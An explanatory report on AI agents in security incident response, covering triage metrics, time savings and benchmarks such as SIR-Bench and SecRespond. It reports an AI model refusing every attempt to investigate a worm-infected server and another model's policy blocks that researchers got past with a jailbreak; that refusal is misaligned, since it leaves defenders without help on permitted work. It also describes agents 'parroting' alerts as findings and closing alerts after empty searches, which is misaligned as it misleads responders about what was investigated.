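# AI agents in cybersecurity incident response: speed, learned shortcuts and the spread of errors between cases

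## Security investigations and the AI agents that now carry them out

Incident response means finding out whether someone has broken into an organisation's computers, limiting the damage and restoring normal service. Large organisations usually give this work to a security operations centre (SOC), a team that receives alerts, investigates them and starts the response. An alert is a notice from a detection tool that some activity matches a suspicious pattern. An incident is an actual or suspected breach, and one incident can set off many alerts.

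AI agents now do part of the investigating. An agent is a language model that chooses and runs tool calls (such as a search of login records), reads the results and decides what to do next. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of respondents to a survey of 444 security staff used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. The question covered all kinds of AI tools, so the share of SOCs that run agents is presumably lower.

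### One login, from alert to lessons learned

The standard American guide to incident response is Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The 2012 version described a cycle of four phases that a separate team carried out occasionally. The third revision, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues' *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025), drops that model because incidents have become frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months. Response now consists of three functions, Detect, Respond and Recover, all supported by preparation. Organizations use lessons from every step to improve the process as soon as they learn them. The guide has no worked case, so the login example that follows is invented.

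*Detection.* At 03:12 someone uses the right password to sign in to the cloud account of Dana, a payroll clerk, from a country where Dana has never worked. NIST calls this an event, its term for any observable occurrence that involves computing assets. Nelson and colleagues recommend monitoring login attempts for signs of stolen credentials. A detection rule compares the sign-in location with Dana's history and raises an alert.

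*Triage* is the first decision on the alert, whether to close it or escalate it. Closing the alert means ending work on it as harmless, usually with no further review. Escalating it means passing it to a human analyst for deeper investigation. (NIST uses "escalation" more broadly, for adding resources or time to a response.) Dana may be on holiday or using a VPN, a service that makes traffic appear to come from somewhere else, and either would justify closing the alert.

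*Investigation* begins if neither explanation holds. The aim is to find out what the session did after the login. Someone may have set Dana's mail to forward to an outside address, downloaded the payroll files, or moved on to a colleague's account. Nelson and colleagues recommend looking for traces on other likely targets as well as the known one. They warn that a superficial search can let the incident continue indefinitely in places nobody is watching.

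*Containment* stops the attack from spreading. The team ends the session and disables the account. It could instead leave the attacker active to gather evidence, but Nelson and colleagues call such a delay potentially dangerous and want the team to get legal advice first. They accept automatic containment for some cases, provided that human responders can also choose the actions by hand. A mistake at this stage can also do harm. If Dana really was on holiday, disabling the account may delay payroll.

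*Recovery* begins once the team has removed what the attacker left behind, such as the forwarding rule. Dana gets a new password and a working account, and someone checks that the account behaves normally. The *lessons learned* go into an after-action report. The team may also write or amend a playbook, a set of steps for handling cases of the same type, so one finished case can affect how later ones are handled.

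### Who does the work, and how much of it there is

SOCs commonly divide their analysts into tiers. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) describe three in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*. Tier 1 does the initial triage, tier 2 investigates incidents, and tier 3 does forensics and hunts for threats that raised no alert. All three depend on the SIEM (security information and event management), a searchable store of the organisation's security logs and alerts. An analyst or agent that "checks Dana's history" usually queries the SIEM.

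Alert volumes vary so much that no figure is typical. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of language models in security work, cites a median of roughly 100 alerts a day and reports of well over ten thousand at some organisations. Even a moderate load is more than people can read. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* estimates that spending ten minutes on each of 4,500 daily alerts would take nearly 94 full-time analysts working without breaks.

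SOCs seldom publish their own data. A valuable exception is *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, in which Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, whose SOC has nine members. The network produced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of the alerts came from successful attacks, at least 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% were benign triggers, in which the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. Dana on holiday would be a benign trigger. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic found that practitioners attributed most of their false alarms to benign triggers. Better detection rules do not help much with these, because recognising them depends on local facts such as who is travelling.

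The Illinois centre runs an unusually open research network, and Yang and colleagues say its numbers may not apply to companies. In one case there, in November 2021, an attacker broke into a single misconfigured database server and used it to scan and attack other machines, which set off about 1,100 alerts.

### Fixed playbooks and agents

Automation in SOCs is older than language models. A SOAR platform (security orchestration, automation and response) runs playbooks, which are predefined lists of actions for particular kinds of event. The Australian government's guidance *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives isolating a system, blocking traffic and revoking credentials as examples. For Dana's login, a playbook might look up the country, check the travel calendar and disable the account if the calendar is blank. It does this in seconds and the same way every time, even if Dana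 just forgot to fill in the calendar. The guidance lists among the main risks that a badly configured platform mistakes ordinary behaviour for an incident and locks people out.

The order of the steps, and the conditions for each, come from whoever wrote the playbook. An agent works out the next step during the case. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, describe its operation as a loop: observe the current state, choose an action, carry it out, reason over the result, and go round again. On Dana's alert the loop might run like this:

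1. The agent searches for Dana's logins over the past month. All of them came from one city and one laptop. The new one came from an unknown device.
2. The device is unfamiliar, so the agent looks up how the login passed the second check, the approval on a phone. A phone approved it, but that phone joined the account only eleven minutes earlier.
3. The agent now asks where the request to add the phone came from, and gets a network address.
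4. It searches for that address across every account in the company. Two more payroll clerks appear.
5. It escalates the alert with all three accounts named.

A playbook for unusual logins would probably include the search in step 1, but it would include step 4 only if its author had foreseen this particular attack. The agent's freedom to choose its own searches can also lead to errors. If it had searched the wrong hour in step 4, it would have received an empty result, meaning that the search ran correctly and returned no records, and it might have reported a problem with one account instead of three.

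Slack runs a loop of this kind on its own security alerts. Its *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents* describes a "director" agent that poses questions, four "expert" agents that search different data sources, and a "critic" that scores the findings before the director picks the next question. In one case, an alert about a suspicious command turned out to be routine monitoring. But the agents had also traced the chain of programs that led to the command, and a credential was exposed further up that chain. Nobody had asked about credentials, and the expert agent that examined the chain had judged the credential handling secure, but the critic caught the mistake.

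### Measuring a triage agent

Three measures describe how well an agent does triage, and they need reading together.

- **Missed-attack rate:** the attack alerts that the agent closed, divided by all attack alerts. The technical name is the false-negative rate.
- **False-alarm rejection:** the harmless alerts that the agent closed, divided by all harmless alerts. This equals one minus the false-positive rate.
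- **Share sent to analysts:** the alerts that the agent escalated, divided by all alerts.

Accuracy, the proportion of all decisions that were right, is the obvious alternative, and it misleads badly when attacks are rare. Take 10,000 alerts of which 10 are attacks, or one in 1,000. A program that closes everything without looking is right 9,990 times. Compare it with an invented agent that catches 9 of the 10 attacks and wrongly escalates 200 harmless alerts:

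| | Accuracy | Missed-attack rate | False-alarm rejection | Share sent to analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close everything | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Invented agent | 98.0% | 10% | 98.0% | 2.1% |
| Escalate everything | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The useless program, which closes every alert, scores higher than the good agent on accuracy, false-alarm rejection and workload. The last two are what a busy SOC notices first. The program also scores 99.9% on another common measure, the proportion of closed alerts that really were harmless, and would reach 99.99% at the Illinois centre's attack rate of 0.01%. Only 9 of the 209 alerts the good agent sends on are attacks, so an analyst who opens one will usually find nothing. Ndichu and colleagues trace this problem to the base-rate fallacy: when real attacks are rare enough, even a very accurate classifier sends people mostly false alarms.

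Tests of real agents show this pattern. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five agent designs built on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. The design that sent the fewest alerts to analysts, 8.5%, closed 54.2% of the attack alerts, yet its accuracy works out at about 90%.

A missed-attack rate also depends on what counts as an attack. Yang and colleagues count only a successful compromise as a "true attack". In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from an intruder probing a web server for weaknesses, which the Illinois centre might have counted as only an attempt. No triage measure covers attacks that raise no alert. The network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could match against the alert records.

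### Learned shortcuts

A learned shortcut is a rule that an agent follows because it gave right answers or earned reward in past cases, but that fails when a new case differs from them. Suppose Dana's company has many travelling staff, and over two years nearly every foreign login was innocent. A rule to close the alert whenever the password was right and a phone approved the login would then be correct almost every time. The same rule would wrongly close Dana's alert, where the phone that approved the login belonged to the attacker.

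An agent can pick up such a rule during training, which changes the model itself. The two routes Nie and colleagues list are further training on solved tasks and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outcomes. Earlier triage software already learned from analysts' past decisions. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on teams of triage agents, cites a system called AACT that imitates analysts to close harmless alerts, and groups it with systems that reduce workload while missing a small share of attacks. But Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts facing a constant stream of false alarms start to skim by severity score or suppress whole categories of alert. A model that learns from their decisions could learn these shortcuts too.

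Stored past cases are another source. An agent's memory may hold records or lessons from earlier tasks, which the system gives the agent when a similar task arrives. If one of them reads "foreign payroll logins are staff on holiday", the agent may apply it to Dana without any change to the underlying model. A team can delete a bad record in a minute, but must retrain or replace the model to remove a habit learned in training.

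People also observe habits in a model without knowing where they came from. Slack's first prototype, little more than a 300-word prompt, sometimes did excellent work and sometimes jumped to a "convenient or spurious conclusion". Telling it to question its evidence helped only a little. Tsegai and colleagues found that when none of an agent's searches returned any records, the agent usually closed the alert. Across the five agent designs, this was right 937 times and missed an attack 211 times, so it was correct in 82% of cases. Closing alerts at random would have been correct just as often, because 82% of all the alerts in the test were harmless.

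The model may have learned to treat "nothing found" as "nothing wrong", but the evidence does not establish this. Tsegai and colleagues gave the agents no training for the task, which leaves the model's general training, the wording of the prompts and the design of the search tools as possible causes. None of the five designs included a check on whether the agent had searched enough. The attacks that left few records may also have been harder to recognise for other reasons. To show that a stored case caused a habit, someone would have to remove the case and run the same alerts again. To show that training caused it, they would have to compare two copies of a model, one trained with the suspect examples and one without. Until someone has done that, "habit" is a safer term than "learned shortcut", which is a hypothesis about the habit's origin.

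## Which steps an agent speeds up, and by how much

An analyst has five jobs to do before anyone can decide on Dana's alert: collect context, write log queries, put the events in order, compare them with known threats, and draft a report. A job suits an agent if analysts repeat it all day, checking the result takes less time than producing it, and a mistake is easy to undo. All five are repetitive, but they differ a lot in how easily an analyst can check the result.

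### The five jobs

Collecting context is the step best suited to an agent. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, estimates that gathering and piecing together evidence takes about half of an analyst's effort on an investigation. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-month study during which two of the researchers took shifts as analysts in a university SOC. The team built an agent, the Companion, for the chores they found there. For a typical ticket (the SOC's record of an alert), an analyst looked up the outside address in reputation services, searched the SIEM for the internal machine that had contacted it, found which device held that machine's address at the time, and looked up the device's owner. Each lookup needed a value from the previous one, and analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs.

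The Companion could read from these systems but not change them, so a failed run wasted an investigation but did no other damage. On 12 of 108 tickets, its searches found nothing, and the analyst supplied the missing device, user or traffic details by hand.

Some context can be gathered without a language model. Elastic, a company that sells a SIEM and runs it on its own network, first sends every alert through fixed queries, up to 16 of them for alerts that involve an internet address. One query checks whether the same address had a low-risk staff login in the past 24 hours, and a single match is enough for the workflow to close the alert. Such a query is fast and gives the same answer every time, but it could close an alert about an intruder working through an employee's laptop, because the intruder would share the laptop's address.

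For each remaining alert, the system runs further queries across more than 20 data sources, including recent cases with the same details. A narrow agent reads the results and closes the alert if it is highly confident of a false alarm. This usually takes under a minute and uses about 50,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes), while Elastic says a general-purpose agent can use 500,000 or more. Specialised agents investigate the alerts that are still open. Their instructions forbid them to give a verdict, so that one agent's interpretation does not sway the final agent, which reads the whole case and decides.

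Log queries are harder to check. Each SIEM has its own query language, and a model can easily invent a field that does not exist. Saju and Azim (2026), in *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations*, gave the model a list of permitted keywords and fields, extracts from the official documentation, and similar queries that already worked. With this help, 88% of the generated queries ran without changes. An analyst can see at once when a query fails to run, but one that runs may still search the wrong hour. The 88% figure does not measure such mistakes, and someone has to read the query to catch them. AWS advertises that users of its investigation agent can ask questions in plain language without knowing the syntax, but users who do not know the syntax are the least able to spot a wrong search.

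A detection rule is in effect a query that runs permanently, so a mistake in one keeps causing trouble after the case is over. InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations*, an engineer's account, describes agents that write such rules for the core of a 5G phone network. The agents have produced more than 80 rules, and the human time per rule fell from about three hours to fifteen minutes. Each rule comes with test data, a reviewer agent checks it against fixed policy code, and people inspect a sample. An older kind of statistical model screens the network data first and passes only unusual samples to the agents' language models, which keeps costs down but means that an attack resembling normal traffic would never reach the agents.

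The average times to detect and respond to an incident each fell by about 40%, according to the operator's internal benchmark against its previous system. The new system appears to be the one at the telecoms company Orange that CNCF's *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (2026) describes as still in development in June 2026, with a rollout under way.

An analyst can check any timeline entry against the log record behind it, but an event that the agent left out is much harder to notice. Slack built its present service partly to control this kind of variation. After the 300-word prompt proved unreliable, its engineers split the investigation into separate model calls, each with one purpose and a fixed output format. In the first phase, the director agent asks all four experts its question, to cover every data source. In the second it picks one expert to follow a lead, and in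 the third it writes the report. After each round, the critic merges the findings it considers credible into a running timeline. The director, which runs on the most expensive model, receives only this condensed version, so a finding that the critic wrongly scores low could drop out of the investigation. Slack gives no time figures, but says its on-call staff are moving from gathering evidence to supervising the agents.

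AWS's agent also builds a timeline. When a customer reports leaked credentials, it first asks which user they belong to, when they leaked and whether anyone has replaced them. Then it looks up the actions taken with the credentials, the permissions they carried, and any new accounts or servers.

Looking up known threats that match the evidence is easy, but errors arise in deciding whether a match applies. One alert at the university linked to a report on a piece of malware as background. The Companion looked up the malware and then wrote as though it had been found on the machine in question. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes a similar error in the same group's smaller test of an earlier version. A rule for database attacks had fired because a picture's file name contained "Reverse(1)". The agent called the traffic malicious and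 recommended isolating the machine, which might have taken a working university web server offline. It changed its assessment after an analyst told it to look at the traffic itself.

Report drafting has the clearest record of use. A practitioner in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) said that analysts spend a lot of time filling in report templates and summarising alerts. Analysts can also correct a draft before filing it. At the university, analysts kept some or all of the Companion's text on 91% of the 108 tickets, but kept its verdict on only 67% and its recommended action on 69%. Much of the difference came from the analysts' local knowledge. The Companion was uncertain about 40 alerts, and analysts closed 26 of them as harmless, 15 because students on that network often set up a kind of connection that looks suspicious elsewhere.

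Analysts barely used the Companion at first, because they had to repeat its lookups to trust them. The team then made it attach screenshots of the pages it consulted, and in the last four weeks analysts ran almost half of the SOC's tickets through it. Analysts could use the screenshots to confirm that a lookup was real, but a draft could still contain unsupported claims. One draft named a suspicious web domain that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, and the analyst caught the error by asking where the domain had come from.

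### How much time analysts save

Elastic says a 30-minute investigation now takes under 3 minutes. The 30 minutes is its estimate of how long an experienced analyst needs for a complex alert. Only the software's running time counts toward the 3 minutes, not the time an analyst then spends reading the case. AWS's claim of "hours to minutes" isn't based on a measured comparison either. Neither company reports a missed-attack rate with its speed claim.

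The small university test is more informative than its size suggests. The researchers worked through eight real tickets twice each, once by hand and once with the agent, and alternated which came first. They report an average saving of about 40%. Whichever method came second had an advantage, because the researchers already knew the case, so it helps to separate first passes from second ones:

| Average minutes per ticket | First pass | Second pass |
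|---|---|---|
| By hand | 15.9 | 10.4 |
| With the agent | 10.0 | 6.9 |

The agent appeared to save 56% of the time on tickets done by hand first, but only 4% on tickets where the agent went first. Comparing only first passes gives a saving of 37%, which is probably the fairest figure, although it compares different tickets. One of the eight tickets took longer with the agent because the researcher had to decode some network traffic by hand on the first pass and already knew how to do it on the second. The people who did the timing had also built the tool.

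The later field study used other analysts and live tickets, and reached a similar estimate of a 30–50% time saving for the three heaviest users. One closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes with the Companion and estimated that they took about 15 minutes by hand. Another took 20.6 minutes with it, but the saving is unclear because this analyst's manual estimates were 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. All the manual times are from memory. Analysts also chose which tickets to give the Companion, and may have picked ones it would handle well.

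Random assignment avoids that last problem. In the study behind the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), 148 participants investigated two simulated alerts, one about a publicly accessible storage bucket and one about failed logins. They were randomly assigned to use either a commercial agent from Dropzone AI or ordinary security tools. Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents* reports that the first alert took 58 minutes with the agent and 105 without it, a saving of 45%. The second took 30 minutes with the agent and 78 without it, a saving of 61%.

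The Alliance also advertises that the assisted group was 22–29% more accurate, though these figures are percentage points. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), 97% of assisted participants correctly judged whether the first case needed further action, against 68% of the others. On the second case, 85% did, against 63%. (The press release attaches the two gains to the wrong scenarios.) Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but two alerts are too few to estimate how often analysts would miss attacks across a normal day's mix. Participants were also less thorough on the second case than on the first, although the drop was smaller with the agent. The Alliance attributes the drop to fatigue, but it may simply reflect differences between the cases.

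Dropzone says it commissioned the study. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's press release (2025), Dropzone supported the project but had no influence on its content. Microsoft has also studied its own products. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested one of them on phishing emails. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) found that incidents took 30% less time to resolve three months after organisations adopted Microsoft's security assistant, relative to a control group. The 2024 study was observational, so other changes at the adopting organisations could explain some of the drop.

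Practitioners' own reports are less favorable. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) covers a separate survey of 536 respondents, sponsored by a security company. In it, 63% saw significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% in 2025. About two-thirds said that an AI tool had sent their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said more than 20 times. Calculating an error rate from these answers would require knowing how often each team used AI. The rise in reported shortcomings may also reflect heavier use, since the share of respondents using AI in their security strategy went from 50% to 78% over the same year.

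The survey and the timing studies can both be right, because an agent can save time on most alerts and still mislead a team every month. Only 25% of respondents track recall, the share of attacks the agent detects, while 45% track time and cost savings.

### Net time saved in a day

Bromiley observes that many teams which adopted AI to reduce their workload have taken on the extra work of checking it. A fair estimate of the saving has to subtract that work:

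*Net minutes saved = alerts × (manual time − agent time − review time − share redone × cost of redoing one)*

In this illustrative example, a SOC investigates 60 alerts a day, each taking 15 minutes by hand. With an agent, the analyst spends 3 minutes per alert starting the agent and waiting for it (agent time), then 4 minutes reviewing its work. One case in ten has to be redone, which takes 20 minutes, with 15 to investigate by hand and 5 to correct the record. Rework therefore adds an average of 2 minutes per alert.

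| Case | Manual | Agent | Review | Rework | Saved per alert | Saved per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 15 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 min | 6 hours |
| Agent finishes before the analyst arrives | 15 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 9 min | 9 hours |
| Evidence is slow to check | 15 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 1 min | 1 hour |
| Four cases in ten need redoing | 15 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 0 min | 0 hours |
| Alerts take only 8 minutes by hand | 8 | 3 | 4 | 1.3 | −0.3 min | −18 minutes |

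Comparing 15 minutes by hand with 3 minutes for the agent suggests a saving of 12 hours a day, but under the starting assumptions the SOC saves only half of that. Review time matters a great deal, which fits what happened when the Companion gained screenshots. Short routine alerts may not be worth handing to the agent unless it runs in advance, and Elastic's fixed queries would be better for clearing many of them.

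The rework column counts only the mistakes that someone notices. If the agent closes a case that was a real attack and nobody reopens it, the calculation counts it as a quick success. A SOC therefore needs the missed-attack rate alongside any figure for time saved.

### When the delay is the queue

An agent can save analysts much of their working time without bringing the decision forward by much. Dana's alert arrives at 03:12. Suppose the analysts start at 08:00 and need 30 minutes by hand, so they decide at 08:30, more than five hours after the login. An agent that cuts their work to 7 minutes brings the decision forward to 08:07. This reduces the working time by 77%, but the total delay by only 7%.

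An agent that starts by itself at 03:12 could have the evidence ready by 03:15. This helps Dana's company only if the result wakes someone on call or the agent has permission to end the session. Otherwise the finished case waits until 08:00, as the alert did. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, Bromiley recalls an intrusion where the attacker went from exploring the network to moving between machines within minutes. With an attacker that fast, the five-hour wait matters far more than the 30 minutes.

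Queues also form while analysts are at work, and here a modest saving can have a surprisingly large effect. If alerts arrive at random and handling times vary widely, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait for one analyst:

*Average wait = handling time × u ÷ (1 − u)*, where *u* is the share of time the analyst is busy.

An analyst who receives 3.6 alerts an hour and spends 15 minutes on each is busy 90% of the time, and an alert waits 135 minutes on average before the analyst opens it. If the agent saves 6 minutes per alert, as in the starting case above, the analyst is busy 54% of the time and the average wait drops by about two hours, to about 11 minutes.

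Some of the largest reported time savings probably include this kind of waiting. Saju and Azim report that their system cut average triage time from hours to under ten minutes, yet none of the eight university tickets took more than 19 minutes to work through by hand. In the field study, the time from opening a ticket in the Companion to closing it ranged from 2.2 minutes to about five days. The longest times were for tickets that analysts had left open, which a faster agent would not have prevented.

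At the telecoms operator, the important queue was for new detection rules. According to InfoQ's account, the team that writes them is usually the bottleneck in a mature SOC, so the delay to measure is how long a new kind of attack goes without a rule. Writing rules faster shortens that delay but can lengthen the analysts' queue, because new rules produce new alerts. If the analyst in the example received 6 alerts an hour instead of 3.6, they would again be busy 90% of the time, even with the agent's help, and the average wait would return to 81 minutes.

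## How complete agents' investigations are when tested

A fast agent still has to find out what happened. Suppose one escalates Dana's alert with this report: "Dana's account signed in at 03:12 from a country where Dana has never worked. The sign-in is consistent with stolen credentials. Verdict: probable attack." The verdict is right, but every fact in the report was already in the alert, so the agent could have written the report without running a search.

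In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) call this *alert parroting*, which means restating an alert as a finding without discovering new evidence. On the triage measures described earlier, the parroted report scores as well as a real investigation, which would have turned up the newly added phone and the two other payroll clerks. But at containment, a team that has only the parroted report disables Dana's account and leaves the intruder in the other two clerks' accounts.

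A learned shortcut can produce such a report. Begimher and colleagues give the example of an agent that labels alerts about stolen credentials as attacks because they usually are. An analyst can check a report for parroting by crossing out everything already in the alert and reading what is left, but analysts seldom do this when the agent closes the alert.

### SIR-Bench: counting what the agent adds

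Begimher and colleagues at AWS based their benchmark on 129 incident patterns from the company's own response records. For each pattern, their software built a small cloud environment, carried out the attack in it and kept the resulting logs. A language model then produced variations with other names, regions, timings or techniques, and security engineers rejected about 15% of them. The final set has 794 cases, of which 475 are attacks and 319 are false alarms from legitimate activity, such as administrators' work. Many cases are variations on the same pattern, so they provide less information than 794 unrelated incidents would.

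The engineers also listed the facts that a thorough investigation of each case should establish, and marked as new findings those an agent could learn only by searching. If the alert reports leaked credentials, a new finding might be that someone used them to enter a second account or copied data from a storage bucket to an outside address. The engineers' lists of new findings for the same case overlapped by 81% on average, so experts do not fully agree on what a complete investigation contains.

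A program checks the agent's report against the list by measuring how much their wording overlaps. Its results matched those of human markers 91.3% of the time, although a sentence that names the wrong account but otherwise matches the list could presumably still pass.

AWS tested one agent, its own, and does not name the model inside it. Averaged over ten runs, the agent caught 97.1% of the attacks and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms. The reported average is 5.67 new findings per case. The results by type of case are more informative:

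| Type of case | Attacks detected | False alarms rejected | Expected new findings that the agent found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 97.3% | 76.8% | 41.9% |
| Brute force (password guessing) | 99.3% | 61.0% | 35.7% |
| Misconfiguration | 94.0% | 82.7% | 25.2% |
| Malicious file execution | 96.3% | 47.8% | 18.0% |
| Overall, as published | 97.1% | 73.4% | 41.9% |
| Overall, recalculated from the four types | 97.1% | about 69% | about 34% |

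The last two rows should agree, but they don't. The published coverage of 41.9% equals the figure for the best category, so it cannot be the average when the other three are lower. In the same table of findings, 68.4% of attack cases reach five new findings but only 64.6% reach three, although any case with five also has three. Weighting each category by its number of attacks gives 45% of cases with five or more. Averaging over ten runs cannot explain these gaps. The average of 5.67 new findings is also doubtful, because if the category figures are right, the best 31% of cases would have to average more than ten each.

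A second slip is probably harmless. Begimher and colleagues combine the two triage figures into one score that gives extra weight to catching attacks. With *D* for the share of attacks detected and *R* for the share of false alarms rejected, the standard form of the formula is:

*Score = (1 + β²) × D × R ÷ (β² × R + D)*

(The usual version has precision, the share of escalated alerts that are attacks, in place of *R*.) With β set to 3, as in the paper, and *D* and *R* in their standard positions, the formula gives about 0.94 for the agent and 0.86 for the paper's estimate of human analysts. Those are the scores the paper reports, but its printed formula swaps *D* and *R* in the denominator, which puts the extra weight on rejecting false alarms. That version gives 0.75 for the agent and 0.76 for the human analysts, so the team presumably calculated with the right formula and misprinted it.

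The human estimate calls for some caution because it comes from general data on SOC operations, and there is no report of analysts working through the same 794 cases. In the general data, experienced analysts catch 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms.

In the malicious-file cases, the agent could read only CloudTrail, AWS's record of requests to its cloud services, which does not show what programs do inside a server. Most of the relevant evidence was therefore out of reach, and the agent found 18% of the expected new facts. It still caught 96% of the attacks, but it also called more than half of the harmless cases attacks, which suggests that it leans towards "attack" when it has little evidence. That habit is safer than the one Tsegai and colleagues observed, in which agents closed alerts after empty results, but a high detection rate produced this way is weak evidence that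 the agent can investigate malware.

The agent ran every tool that the engineers expected, in every type of case, but still missed well over half of the new findings. A SOC that audits its agent by confirming that the required searches took place would have found no problem.

About 60% of the SIR-Bench cases are attacks. If only ten in 10,000 alerts were attacks, as in the earlier example, an agent that rejected 73.4% of false alarms would still send about 2,660 of them to analysts.

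### SecRespond: ten computers after a break-in

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test, in which the attacker has already succeeded. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Alibaba, attacked ten cloud servers and saved a copy of each disk. The agent receives a read-only copy, along with the alerts and scan results from a security product. It has to reconstruct the intrusion, list the server's weaknesses and write a repair plan. The researchers designed the attacks so that 30–40% of the attacker's actions raise alerts. The rest leave only files or changed settings on the disk, which an agent that only follows the alerts has no reason to check.

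The scoring uses 280 checkpoints. For detection, a report earns up to three points per checkpoint: one for noticing the problem, one for citing evidence and one for identifying the correct cause. For planning, it earns one point for a correct fix and one for a complete fix, which includes checking that the repair worked. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro each grade every report. On a sample of 60 checkpoints, their grades correlated at 0.96 with a security expert's and were slightly stricter.

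One of the ten, called SSH-Miner, is a Linux server with a weak password on its root account, the account with full control of the machine. The attack went like this:

1. The attacker guessed the root password with an automated tool.
2. He or she installed a program that mines cryptocurrency, using the server's processor and electricity.
3. To bring the program back after a cleanup, the attacker set up three forms of *persistence*: a scheduled task, a system service with the innocent name "system-update-helper", and an addition to *.bashrc*, a file of commands that normally run whenever root opens a command line.
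4. The attacker cleared the login record.

The security product raised five alerts, covering the successful password guessing, the mining program, the scheduled task, a change to what starts automatically, and the program's network connection. All 23 models found what the alerts pointed to, and few went further:

| Trace on the server | Did an alert point to it? | Models that found it |
|---|---|---|
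| Mining program | Yes | 23 of 23 |
| Scheduled task | Yes | 23 of 23 |
| Disguised service | Probably (the automatic-start alert) | 23 of 23 |
| Addition to *.bashrc* | No | 8 of 23 |
| Leftovers of the password-guessing tool | No | 1 of 23, with partial credit |

The eight models that found the *.bashrc* addition were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7 Max. A team working from any of the other fifteen reports would stop the mining program, delete the task and the service, and consider the server clean. The next time someone logged in as root, quite possibly the responder checking the repair, the commands left in *.bashrc* would run and presumably restart the program.

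An agent can miss a backdoor and still score highly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed the *.bashrc* addition completely, yet it tied with Opus 4.7 for the best detection score on this server, 77.8%, because a missed backdoor lowers the score no more than any other missed checkpoint.

The models may also have been partly repeating the alerts. Nearly every model got full marks for reporting that the attacker got in by guessing the password, but this was already in one of the alerts. None scored more than one point out of three for recovering the evidence of the guessing. Full marks for identifying how the attacker got in did require citing some evidence, so those models had looked at something.

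An agent can find a backdoor and still write a poor plan for removing it. GPT-5.5 earned all three detection points for the *.bashrc* addition but averaged 0.67 out of 2 for its plan to remove it. Opus 4.7 wrote the highest-scoring repair plan for the server, at 83.3%, but did not recommend blocking the attacker's network address.

### The 23 models across all ten servers

Every model did better at finding problems than at planning repairs:

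| Developer | Models, with detection and planning scores (%) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 79.0 and 65.7 (nine servers); Opus 4.6: 78.2 and 58.0; Opus 4.5: 69.5 and 56.4; Sonnet 4.6: 74.7 and 59.1; Sonnet 4.5: 69.7 and 61.2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 70.7 and 36.0; GPT-5.4 Pro: 72.5 and 40.7; GPT-5.4: 60.7 and 33.2; GPT-5.2 Pro: 66.2 and 37.1 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 54.8 and 31.5; Gemini 3 Flash: 57.4 and 32.9 |
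| Alibaba | Qwen3.7 Max: 78.0 and 54.3; Qwen3.7 Plus: 75.6 and 58.8; Qwen3.6 Plus: 68.4 and 48.3; Qwen3.5 Plus: 63.5 and 44.0 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1: 76.3 and 59.2; GLM-5: 64.9 and 45.9 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro: 73.2 and 53.4; V3.2: 59.2 and 43.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6: 65.8 and 43.0; Kimi K2.5: 62.1 and 50.7 |
| MiniMax | M2.7: 60.1 and 40.0; M2.5: 52.4 and 32.9 |

No model fully investigated and repaired any server. The best result, 72.4%, is the average of Opus 4.7's two scores and covers only nine servers. Opus 4.7 refused every attempt at the tenth, which was attacked with a worm hidden in a software package, on safety grounds. Excluding refusals is reasonable for measuring skill, but a SOC with that infected server would have received no help. If the refused server counted as zero, Opus 4.7's average would drop to about 65%, behind six other models.

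*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5, like Anthropic's model, ran into policy blocks when tested on security investigations. The researchers got past the blocks with a jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a model's restrictions. A SOC would do better to find out in advance which kinds of case its model refuses, and keep another model ready for them, than to rely on jailbreaks.

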